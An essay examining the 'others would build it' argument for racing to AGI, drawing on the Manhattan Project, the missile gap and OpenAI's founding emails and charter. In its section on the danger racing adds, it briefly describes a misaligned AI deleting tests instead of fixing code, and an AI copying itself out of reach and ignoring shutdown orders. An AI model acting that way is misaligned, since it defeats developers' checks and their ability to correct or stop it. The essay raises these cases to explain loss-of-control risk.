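# Racing to Build AGI First: The "Others Would Build It" Argument and the Hypocrisy Charge

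## The argument for building AGI first and the objections to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. One such system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a chemistry experiment as well as specialists do now. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Many American politicians and technology executives argue that the United States must build AGI first because otherwise China will. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, says this argument became prominent in 2024. Two essays from that year did most to spread it: *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

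Politicians state the argument briefly. After several technology leaders called for slower development in September 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported both remarks. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collected statements from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who saw "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and the Democratic senator Chris Coons, who warned that a Chinese lead would mean better Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks on American industry. Coons names some harms, but none of the four explains how a lead in AI becomes a victory, or what damage the race itself might do.

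Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains a large advantage over everyone else, perhaps a decisive one.
3. A rival would build it whether or not we do.
4. The rival's victory would be much worse than ours.
5. Racing raises our chance of winning by enough to outweigh the danger it adds.

"We" usually means the United States. Racing means speeding up one's own AI development to reach AGI before a rival, while spending more money or accepting less safety or stability. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute something close to the first four premises to advocates of racing and direct most of their criticism at the fifth.

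### What the winner would gain

Critics of racing dispute premise 1 least, since most of the dangers they warn of also require powerful AI to arrive soon. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that estimates have shortened quickly since then, and that many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it is already here. This premise makes the argument urgent, since nobody would have much reason to cut corners today if AGI were fifty years away.

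Premise 2 depends mostly on what would come after AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, for instance a system that could finish in a week research that would take a large laboratory ten years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs how advocates expect superintelligence to lead to world power. In their account, AI systems first take over AI research itself. Progress is then no longer limited by the speed of human researchers, each generation of systems builds the next one faster, and the leader's small advantage grows. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The leader then puts its systems to military use, with cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, swarms of drones, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence.

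The end point is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state would have one if, for example, it could disable all of its rivals' nuclear missiles before anyone launched them. Critics doubt that a lead of months would last long enough to give a state this advantage, and the essayist Gwern, in *winning arms races*, asks advocates what the winner is supposed to do once the others catch up. Advocates can weaken premise 2 to claim only a large but temporary advantage, which is easier to believe. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, losing the race is much less frightening if the loser can recover.

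### Whether the rival would build it anyway

Premise 3, the rival premise, has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that China will probably try to build AGI at some point. The strong reading is that China will build it as fast as it can no matter what the United States does. The argument requires something close to the strong reading, because otherwise American restraint might slow China down and American haste might speed it up.

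That second possibility is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose a country builds a missile shield only to protect its cities. Its neighbour thinks the country is preparing to attack without fear of retaliation, and builds more missiles. Both are now less safe, though neither wanted a contest. Similarly, if the United States began a crash programme for AGI because it expected China to race, the programme could help cause China to do so.

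Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the strategic problem with numerical payoffs, of which only the ranking matters. The table shows the payoff to one of two countries in each situation, first as advocates of racing see it and then after two corrections.

| Situation | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
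| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), so both countries race and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. Counting the dangers makes that outcome worse without changing either country's best move. With the last correction, racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing has stopped being the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because on the same numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is still better if the rival races. Their case depends on a further claim, that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. They take no stand on what to do about an opponent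 who is certain to race regardless, and they deny that any real opponent is like that.

They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival. This could matter more than either correction. If the payoff when both race fell below 0, holding back would be the better reply even to a rival who was racing.

The rival premise could also fail if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) that Chinese companies advance largely by "distillation", training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Hyams expects that if American companies slowed down, the Chinese ones probably would too, whatever their government wanted. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence,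 and jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

### Better for whom?

Supporters of premise 4 usually argue that an authoritarian state with a decisive strategic advantage could make its rule permanent and worldwide, ending free elections and entrenching mass surveillance. People draw two different conclusions from this argument.

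The self-interested version of the argument is that racing is good for the United States. It depends little on premise 4, since any rival able to dominate the country would threaten its security, however that rival governed itself. The moral version is that an American victory is better for the world. Its defenders have to persuade people in Brazil or India, who vote in neither American nor Chinese elections, that the United States would use such power much better than China would. They can argue that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse it. Critics answer that a monopoly on superintelligence might change the country that held it. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could empower a dictator at home, and Mateusz describes a small group of officials and AI developers ending up with most of the effective power in a democracy that the race was meant to protect.

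Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the self-interested version because it assumes less than the moral one, and they think their objections defeat both. But either version could be right while the other is wrong. If an American victory would mainly benefit Americans while a catastrophe would kill people everywhere, racing could be worth the risk for the United States but terrible for the world. Someone may also think an American victory would be so much better for humanity that the country ought to race even at a loss to itself.

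### The danger that racing adds

One side of the comparison in premise 5 depends on how hard it is to keep powerful AI under control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A misaligned system told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of fixing the program. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developers can't reach and keep running after they order it to shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 also counts cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts its definition.

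Racing adds to this danger by leaving less time for safety work before AI reaches any given level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a hypothetical race that doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study systems at each level before more capable ones replaced them. Racing also makes the safety work that does get done less useful. Much of it consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a test result is of little use to a developer who cannot stop without falling behind.

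Alignment does not remove every risk either. A tyrant could still use perfectly obedient AI, and a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might start a war to prevent it. Treaties and laws against such outcomes take years to develop, and a race does not leave enough time for that.

Advocates have two replies. The first is that alignment researchers need capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI also slows the work that would make it safe. The second is that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States far enough ahead to "cash in" some of its lead on extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. The first reply has some force, though it addresses only the technical part of the problem. The second works only if the leader does slow down when the time comes, and Rendall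 and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration regards alignment as important.

Premises 4 and 5 also depend on each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent and, if there is no catastrophe, raises the American chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.5, racing is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.72 against 0.675 for holding back. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.8, holding back is better, with 0.81 against 0.768. Two people can therefore agree about every technical risk and still disagree about racing because one of them fears a Chinese victory more. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry that officials who find defeat unacceptable might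 tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

### What advocates usually leave unstated

The everyday version of the argument leaves out much of this. Mateusz separates four theses that often appear together. "DSA-AI" is his label for AI that would give a state a decisive strategic advantage.

- The theoretical DSA-AI thesis: it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers such an advantage.
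- The beneficial US hegemony thesis: other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first to have it.
- The practical DSA-AI thesis: the United States can get there in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race optimality thesis: trying to get there is the best bet for making American values prevail, even if the attempt provokes a hostile reaction.

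Public debate is nearly always about the last of these and leaves the other three as unstated assumptions, so some large steps in the argument are easy to miss. A technology can be possible in principle but out of reach in practice, and a failed attempt to build it would still change things. Both countries might arm themselves with AI and settle into a standoff like that of the Cold War, with neither able to dominate. AI might also be powerful enough to wreck a civilisation but too unreliable to win a contest for one side. Advocates usually don't explain what "good" means in the second thesis; when pressed, they tend to say good for democratic values, or for humanity. And finishing ahead of China would not necessarily leave the winner better off, since a race can leave both countries worse off than when they started.

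The list does not include the rival premise, so the race optimality thesis has to hold even if the American project provokes a Chinese one. Some advocates accept that burden, but according to Mateusz they more often say that China would race anyway. If so, the American project would not be what causes China to race, and advocates would not need to show that racing is worth it even if China would have held back. Their argument therefore depends heavily on a prediction about another government's behaviour.

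Amadori and colleagues identify another assumption, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. People who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect AI to exterminate or permanently disempower humanity largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether anyone will remain in control of it.

The hypocrisy charge is that people who fear a rival's AGI while racing to build their own apply a double standard or contradict themselves. Hyams calls the China argument a "self-serving con" and notes that the administration making it has reopened sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in an essay where Amodei both fears a Chinese lead in AI and warns that AI could escape human control.

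### Where the premises meet the evidence

Seven cases test the premises. The wartime project to build an atomic bomb before Germany did tests premise 3, since Germany turned out not to be building one. The founding of OpenAI tests premises 3 and 4, since its founders wanted to keep AGI from someone worse and gave everyone else another competitor. Formal models of an AI race bear on premise 5, because they are used to calculate how much extra danger a given chance of winning can justify. The proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission made in 2024, depends largely on premise 2. China's own plans and conduct are the most direct evidence on premise 3. American deregulation and chip sales bear on premise 5, because measures taken in the name of the race may or may not lengthen the American lead. Anthropic's proposals of 2024 to 2026 also bear on premise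 5, because they depend on whether a country can keep a lead over China and would then use it to slow down.

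## The atomic bomb: a race against a German weapon that was not being built

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British help. Both sides of the argument over AGI cite it. For advocates of racing, it shows a democracy getting a terrible weapon before a dictatorship could, and a congressional commission borrowed its name for the crash AGI programme it proposed in 2024. Critics point out that Germany had already given up on a full bomb programme. Both sides have their facts right, but they disagree about what a government should do when it can't be sure what its rival is doing.

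### Why physicists expected a German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. The news spread quickly, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a history written partly with AI in mind. By the end of April 1939 the *New York Times* had discussed huge fission explosions, and the German war office was starting a secret nuclear project.

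Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared what Germany might do with the discovery. On 2 August 1939, he and Albert Einstein addressed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). They warned that one bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port, and said Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the letter did not reach Roosevelt until October, when Europe was already at war.

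The halt in uranium sales was little more than a hint. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who had fled Nazism and were working in Britain, made a fuller argument in their *Memorandum on the Properties of a Radioactive "Super-bomb"*. They admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of such a bomb, but they argued that German physicists could have worked it out too, since the theory was public. A plant to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, might be small enough to escape notice. No shelter would protect a city, and the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use a similar one. Making the material would take months at least, so if Britain waited until it knew of a German bomb, "it would obviously be too late to start production".

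This is very close to the rival premise in the AGI debate. The argument also depended on large underestimates. Frisch and Peierls thought that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, a little over twice what its design needed. A British report of 1941 estimated that a production plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost at least $870 million. These underestimates made a bomb look feasible for Britain, but also like something Germany could build in secret.

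American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German project and was assuming that German scientists were as far along as American ones. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also served Compton's aim of speeding up the American work.

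### What Germany was doing

Compton's assumption was correct until about the end of 1941. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, finds that by then German scientists had established that a reactor could produce energy and explosive material for weapons, at almost the same time as the Allies. A 150-page report urged Army Ordnance, the military office in charge, to begin industrial-scale work. Army Ordnance refused. The war was turning against Germany, important materials were scarce, and even by the report's account a bomb was a distant prospect. Nobody ever reassessed the decision. Research continued in laboratories, but Germany never built the factories that a bomb required.

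The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) dates the decision to June 1942 and attributes it to Hitler. Walker traces that date to Werner Heisenberg, the project's most famous physicist, who overstated the importance of a meeting he had attended with the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Army Ordnance had made the decision more than half a year earlier. Heisenberg also implied that German scientists had held back for moral reasons, but Walker finds no documents to support this. Germany declined to race because of the cost and the delay, so a rival may hold back without having any goodwill.

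However, Germany's restraint depended on ignorance of the American effort. German officials thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed in building a bomb. They might have reconsidered if they had known how much the United States was spending, and Ord reports that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. American AI companies publish their models and announce their spending, so China could hardly overlook an American race the way Germany did.

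### Was it reasonable to race?

Advocates of racing can say that nobody could have known in 1942 that Germany had given up, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later became one of the project's best-known critics, granted the first point in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, writing that "we did not know this at the time". Ord also thinks racing Germany was reasonable. Germany had the industrial capacity to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the race mistaken but says the scientists were "surely right" to push for it in 1942. At its peak the project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, a modest price for protection against even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly.

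The advocates' reading is convincing for 1942, but a bomb might not have protected the Allies in the way the scientists intended. Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat all wanted one to deter Germany from using its own. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, Rotblat concluded that deterrence would have failed, because Hitler, in his bunker, would probably have ordered London's destruction whatever happened to Germany afterwards. If so, an Allied bomb could have helped only by ending the war before Germany had one. Allied saboteurs reduced the danger more directly by attacking Germany's only supply of heavy water, which its reactor design required.

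By 1944 it was also much harder to claim that nobody could have known Germany was not building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, did not set up a dedicated group to gather intelligence on the German work until late 1943, more than a year after Compton's warning. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its agents could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories needed to build a bomb. Groves replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not accept this conclusion as final while "definite possibilities" remained that it was wrong.

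Groves had a point, since failing to find a project does not prove that there isn't one. But hardly any wartime evidence could have met this standard. Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to search German laboratories. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the Allies had captured the remaining scientists and equipment in the spring of 1945. An official who demands this much proof will keep racing almost regardless of what the rival does. The same difficulty arises in judging China's intentions today.

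### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

The physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, at the beginning of 1944. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled seeing at once that the fear of a German weapon had been unfounded. He reasoned that if the Americans needed such an enormous effort, with their industry untouched by war, Germany could not be close to building a bomb. He stayed for most of the year in case the Germans had found a shortcut.

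In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from the 1985 article, Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally, though Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. When it became evident late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Wellerstein, no other scientist left the laboratory.

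Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct, and wanted to see a test before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

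Security officers made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat's example. They had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Their chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Scientists who might have agreed with him therefore never heard his argument. Rotblat was not self-righteous about this and could not promise to act differently in another war.

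Japan was still fighting, and the hope of avoiding an invasion was a serious reason, beyond habit, to finish the bomb. But many of the scientists had begun the work for a different reason. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if its target were Japan. Wellerstein describes a gradual change in the bomb's purpose, from deterring a German bomb to striking first at a country that had none. Because the change was gradual, there was no obvious moment to reconsider the whole project.

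In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him. Ord estimates that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months, and that the Nagasaki bomb three days later killed about 60 per cent as many. The main argument for using the bomb was that an invasion would kill more people. But Szilard also recalled an argument from momentum, in which James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, remarked that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

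### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The physicist Niels Bohr had foreseen an arms race and wanted to bring the Soviets in as partners before anyone used the bomb. Roosevelt liked the idea in 1944, but the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, rejected it. Ord is unsure whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War, but thinks it would have had little downside, since Soviet spies already had access to the secrets.

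In 1946 the United States proposed a form of international control called the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) sets out its terms. An International Atomic Development Authority would take over all dangerous nuclear activities and license the harmless ones. A country would be in breach simply by having its own uranium enrichment plant, which would make cheating easier to detect. Punishment would be automatic. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

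The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own project while the United States still had its bombs. Soviet negotiators wanted them destroyed first. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the two sides haggled until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN commission discussing the plan dissolved in 1952. The United States had offered to give up its lead, but on terms that required the Soviet Union to trust it. An American government that won a race to AGI and then proposed joint control would have the same difficulty.

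The monopoly gave the United States some of what it wanted. The bombs helped bring about Japan's surrender, although Ord leaves open whether the Soviet invasion of Manchuria would have been enough on its own. The monopoly may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, if Stalin was considering one. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, nor did it stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that year or building its own bomb.

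The American monopoly on atomic bombs was not enough for dominance because the United States had few bombs and was unwilling to use them for that purpose. Early estimates put possible production at sixteen to eighteen bombs a year, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control, but Truman did not do so. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union caught up partly with information from the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets detailed knowledge of how to detonate a plutonium bomb.

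These years are evidence against the assumption that the first country to build AGI will automatically dominate the rest, but they do not show that a decisive strategic advantage is impossible. Advocates expect AGI to widen the leader's advantage by speeding up AI research, whereas a stock of bombs does not help design better ones. If they are right, a four-year lead could be long enough to gain a decisive advantage. The leader would still have to keep its methods secret and be willing to act on its advantage. In the 1940s, the United States failed to keep its methods secret and chose not to act on its advantage.

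### The missile gap

Americans soon feared that they were behind in another race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials concluded that the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground, a threat known as the "missile gap". The table compares the official forecasts, taken from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), with the number of missiles the United States had found by 1961.

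| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 probable |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number found | 1961 | 4 |

The last figure comes from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time. The Soviets could have built many more, but around 1958 they chose to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and concentrate on a better model.

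Part of the error came from treating what a rival could do as what it would do. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department officer, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that until 1960 the published comparisons set the missiles the Soviets might build against those the United States planned to build. Estimating the probable number instead helped, but not nearly enough, as the second row shows. Analysts had no firm evidence of large Soviet deployments, but they decided that this did not rule them out. Groves had reasoned in much the same way about Germany.

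Several people also had reasons to prefer high numbers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, consistently made the highest forecasts. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" because he wanted Americans to believe in Soviet strength. Spy satellites later provided better evidence. According to Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*, a mission in late 1961 finally proved that no large missile fields were hidden in Siberia. The United States kept building anyway, and had a thousand Minuteman missiles by 1967.

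American intelligence also underestimated a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely test their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they tested it in August 1949. Since a rival may be stronger or weaker than it looks, there is reason to spend heavily on finding out which, and to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to slow down.

### Where AGI differs from a bomb

The scientists at Los Alamos worried about what Hitler, Truman or Stalin would do with the atomic bomb, but they did not have to worry that it would form a plan of its own, as an AGI might. Developers who failed to align an AGI could lose control of it even if their intentions were good. This makes Frisch and Peierls's deterrence argument weaker for AGI, because a second bomb can at least deter the use of the first, whereas a second uncontrollable AI would add to the danger.

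The Manhattan Project did have one scare of this kind in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Compton, a leader of the project, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He was prepared to lose the race over this one danger. Further calculations convinced the team, including Teller, that such a reaction was impossible, and the work went on.

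Ord is glad that they checked but uneasy that they did it in secret, without outside review, when they badly wanted the answer to be no. Twelve years later, Los Alamos scientists made a serious mistake in a related calculation. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons, but it yielded about three times as much. Teller's colleagues were in a better position than AI developers are, because AI developers have no calculation that could show in advance whether a superintelligence would stay under human control.

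The other differences do not all favour critics of racing. Ord observes that the United States is not fighting a total war and that AI, unlike the bomb, is not primarily a weapon. AI has commercial and medical uses, so delaying it would postpone benefits that the bomb did not offer. But its commercial value also gives companies a reason to continue even if their government learns that no rival is racing. In 1945 the government was the bomb's only customer and could have ended the project by itself.

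## The founding of OpenAI: building AGI to keep it from someone worse

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. They reasoned about Google much as American politicians now reason about China. More than ten years later, we can check how their decision affected the competition. Their reasoning is also unusually well documented because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024, and the case made their private emails public.

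### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn what a start-up might pay. Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation." Both messages are in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of documents from the lawsuit.

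Altman's email contains the strong form of the rival premise, and premise 4 with Google in place of China, but no argument for either. Musk's complaint about Google was more specific. He testified in April 2026 that its co-founder Larry Page had predicted an AI utopia at a meeting in 2015 and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that OpenAI exists because of that remark. Musk was suing OpenAI by then and had reason to tell the story this way, but an email he wrote in 2016 fits it fairly well. He wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*).

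### The founders turn the argument on each other

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. On 12 July that year Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's leading scientist, told Musk that OpenAI needed to produce the best AI results every year, increase its number of processors more than eightfold as soon as possible, and have "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Nine days later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

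If Musk was right, OpenAI's progress would help China, which could have been a reason to develop less. Musk thought it might be "another reason to change course", and Greg Brockman, another founder, replied with a plan to expand. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and eventually become a government project.

The founders then negotiated over who would control the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and control of the board at first. He said this would "change quickly" as the board grew, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship", so they argued that OpenAI should not adopt "a structure where you could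 become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of making money had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied that he'd had enough, and he left in February 2018.

OpenAI (2024) published this correspondence to answer Musk's lawsuit, and its selection favours the company. The correspondence still damages the founding argument. Premise 4 compares a rival's victory with "ours", but within two years the people who had all considered Google untrustworthy were divided over which of them to trust.

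### A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

That year, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites this account from the *New Yorker*.

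This is second-hand evidence, and the official was guessing at Altman's motives. China had publicly stated its ambitions in the plan that Musk had forwarded. But a plan to lead an industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI, and there is no public evidence that China had such a programme in 2017. Arthur Compton's warning of German bombs in 1942 also served his own project, but he was openly guessing, whereas Altman, if the account is right, presented a Chinese project as fact.

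### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". That April, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI first published its charter, a short statement of principles. In it, the company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

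The idea behind the clause is sound. A responsible leader has to hurry when a competitor is close behind. If the competitor drops out, the leader can slow down, and if the competitor also contributes its researchers and computers, the leader can do more safety work.

The clause has large gaps as a safeguard, though. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close to AGI it is. The promise applies only to a project that comes close to AGI "before we do", so it requires nothing of OpenAI while the company believes it is ahead. It also doesn't apply to a leader that OpenAI distrusts, which is how its founders saw Google in 2015. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on how AGI affects society. Keeping the promise would therefore mean giving up that position when it mattered most.

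OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the clause, but it has given it less prominence. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the clause as a safeguard alongside nonprofit control and a cap on investors' profits. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California that its new for-profit company would publish the charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission, but doesn't list amending it among the changes that need the nonprofit's approval or advance notice to the state.

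The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out the company's guiding ideas that April, left out the promise to stop competing. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" at times, to solve serious safety problems before going further. Two companies can collaborate this way while both keep competing. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the charter's condition.

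(A different AGI clause, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison reports that this one apparently ended in April 2026.)

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Philosophers discussed Altman's argument long before he made it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

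Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, seem committed to telling George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not for what others do. If George has to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which act has the best consequences, his actions are no longer really his own. A utilitarian can reply that George's integrity does little to help the people whom the zealous chemist's weapons kill.

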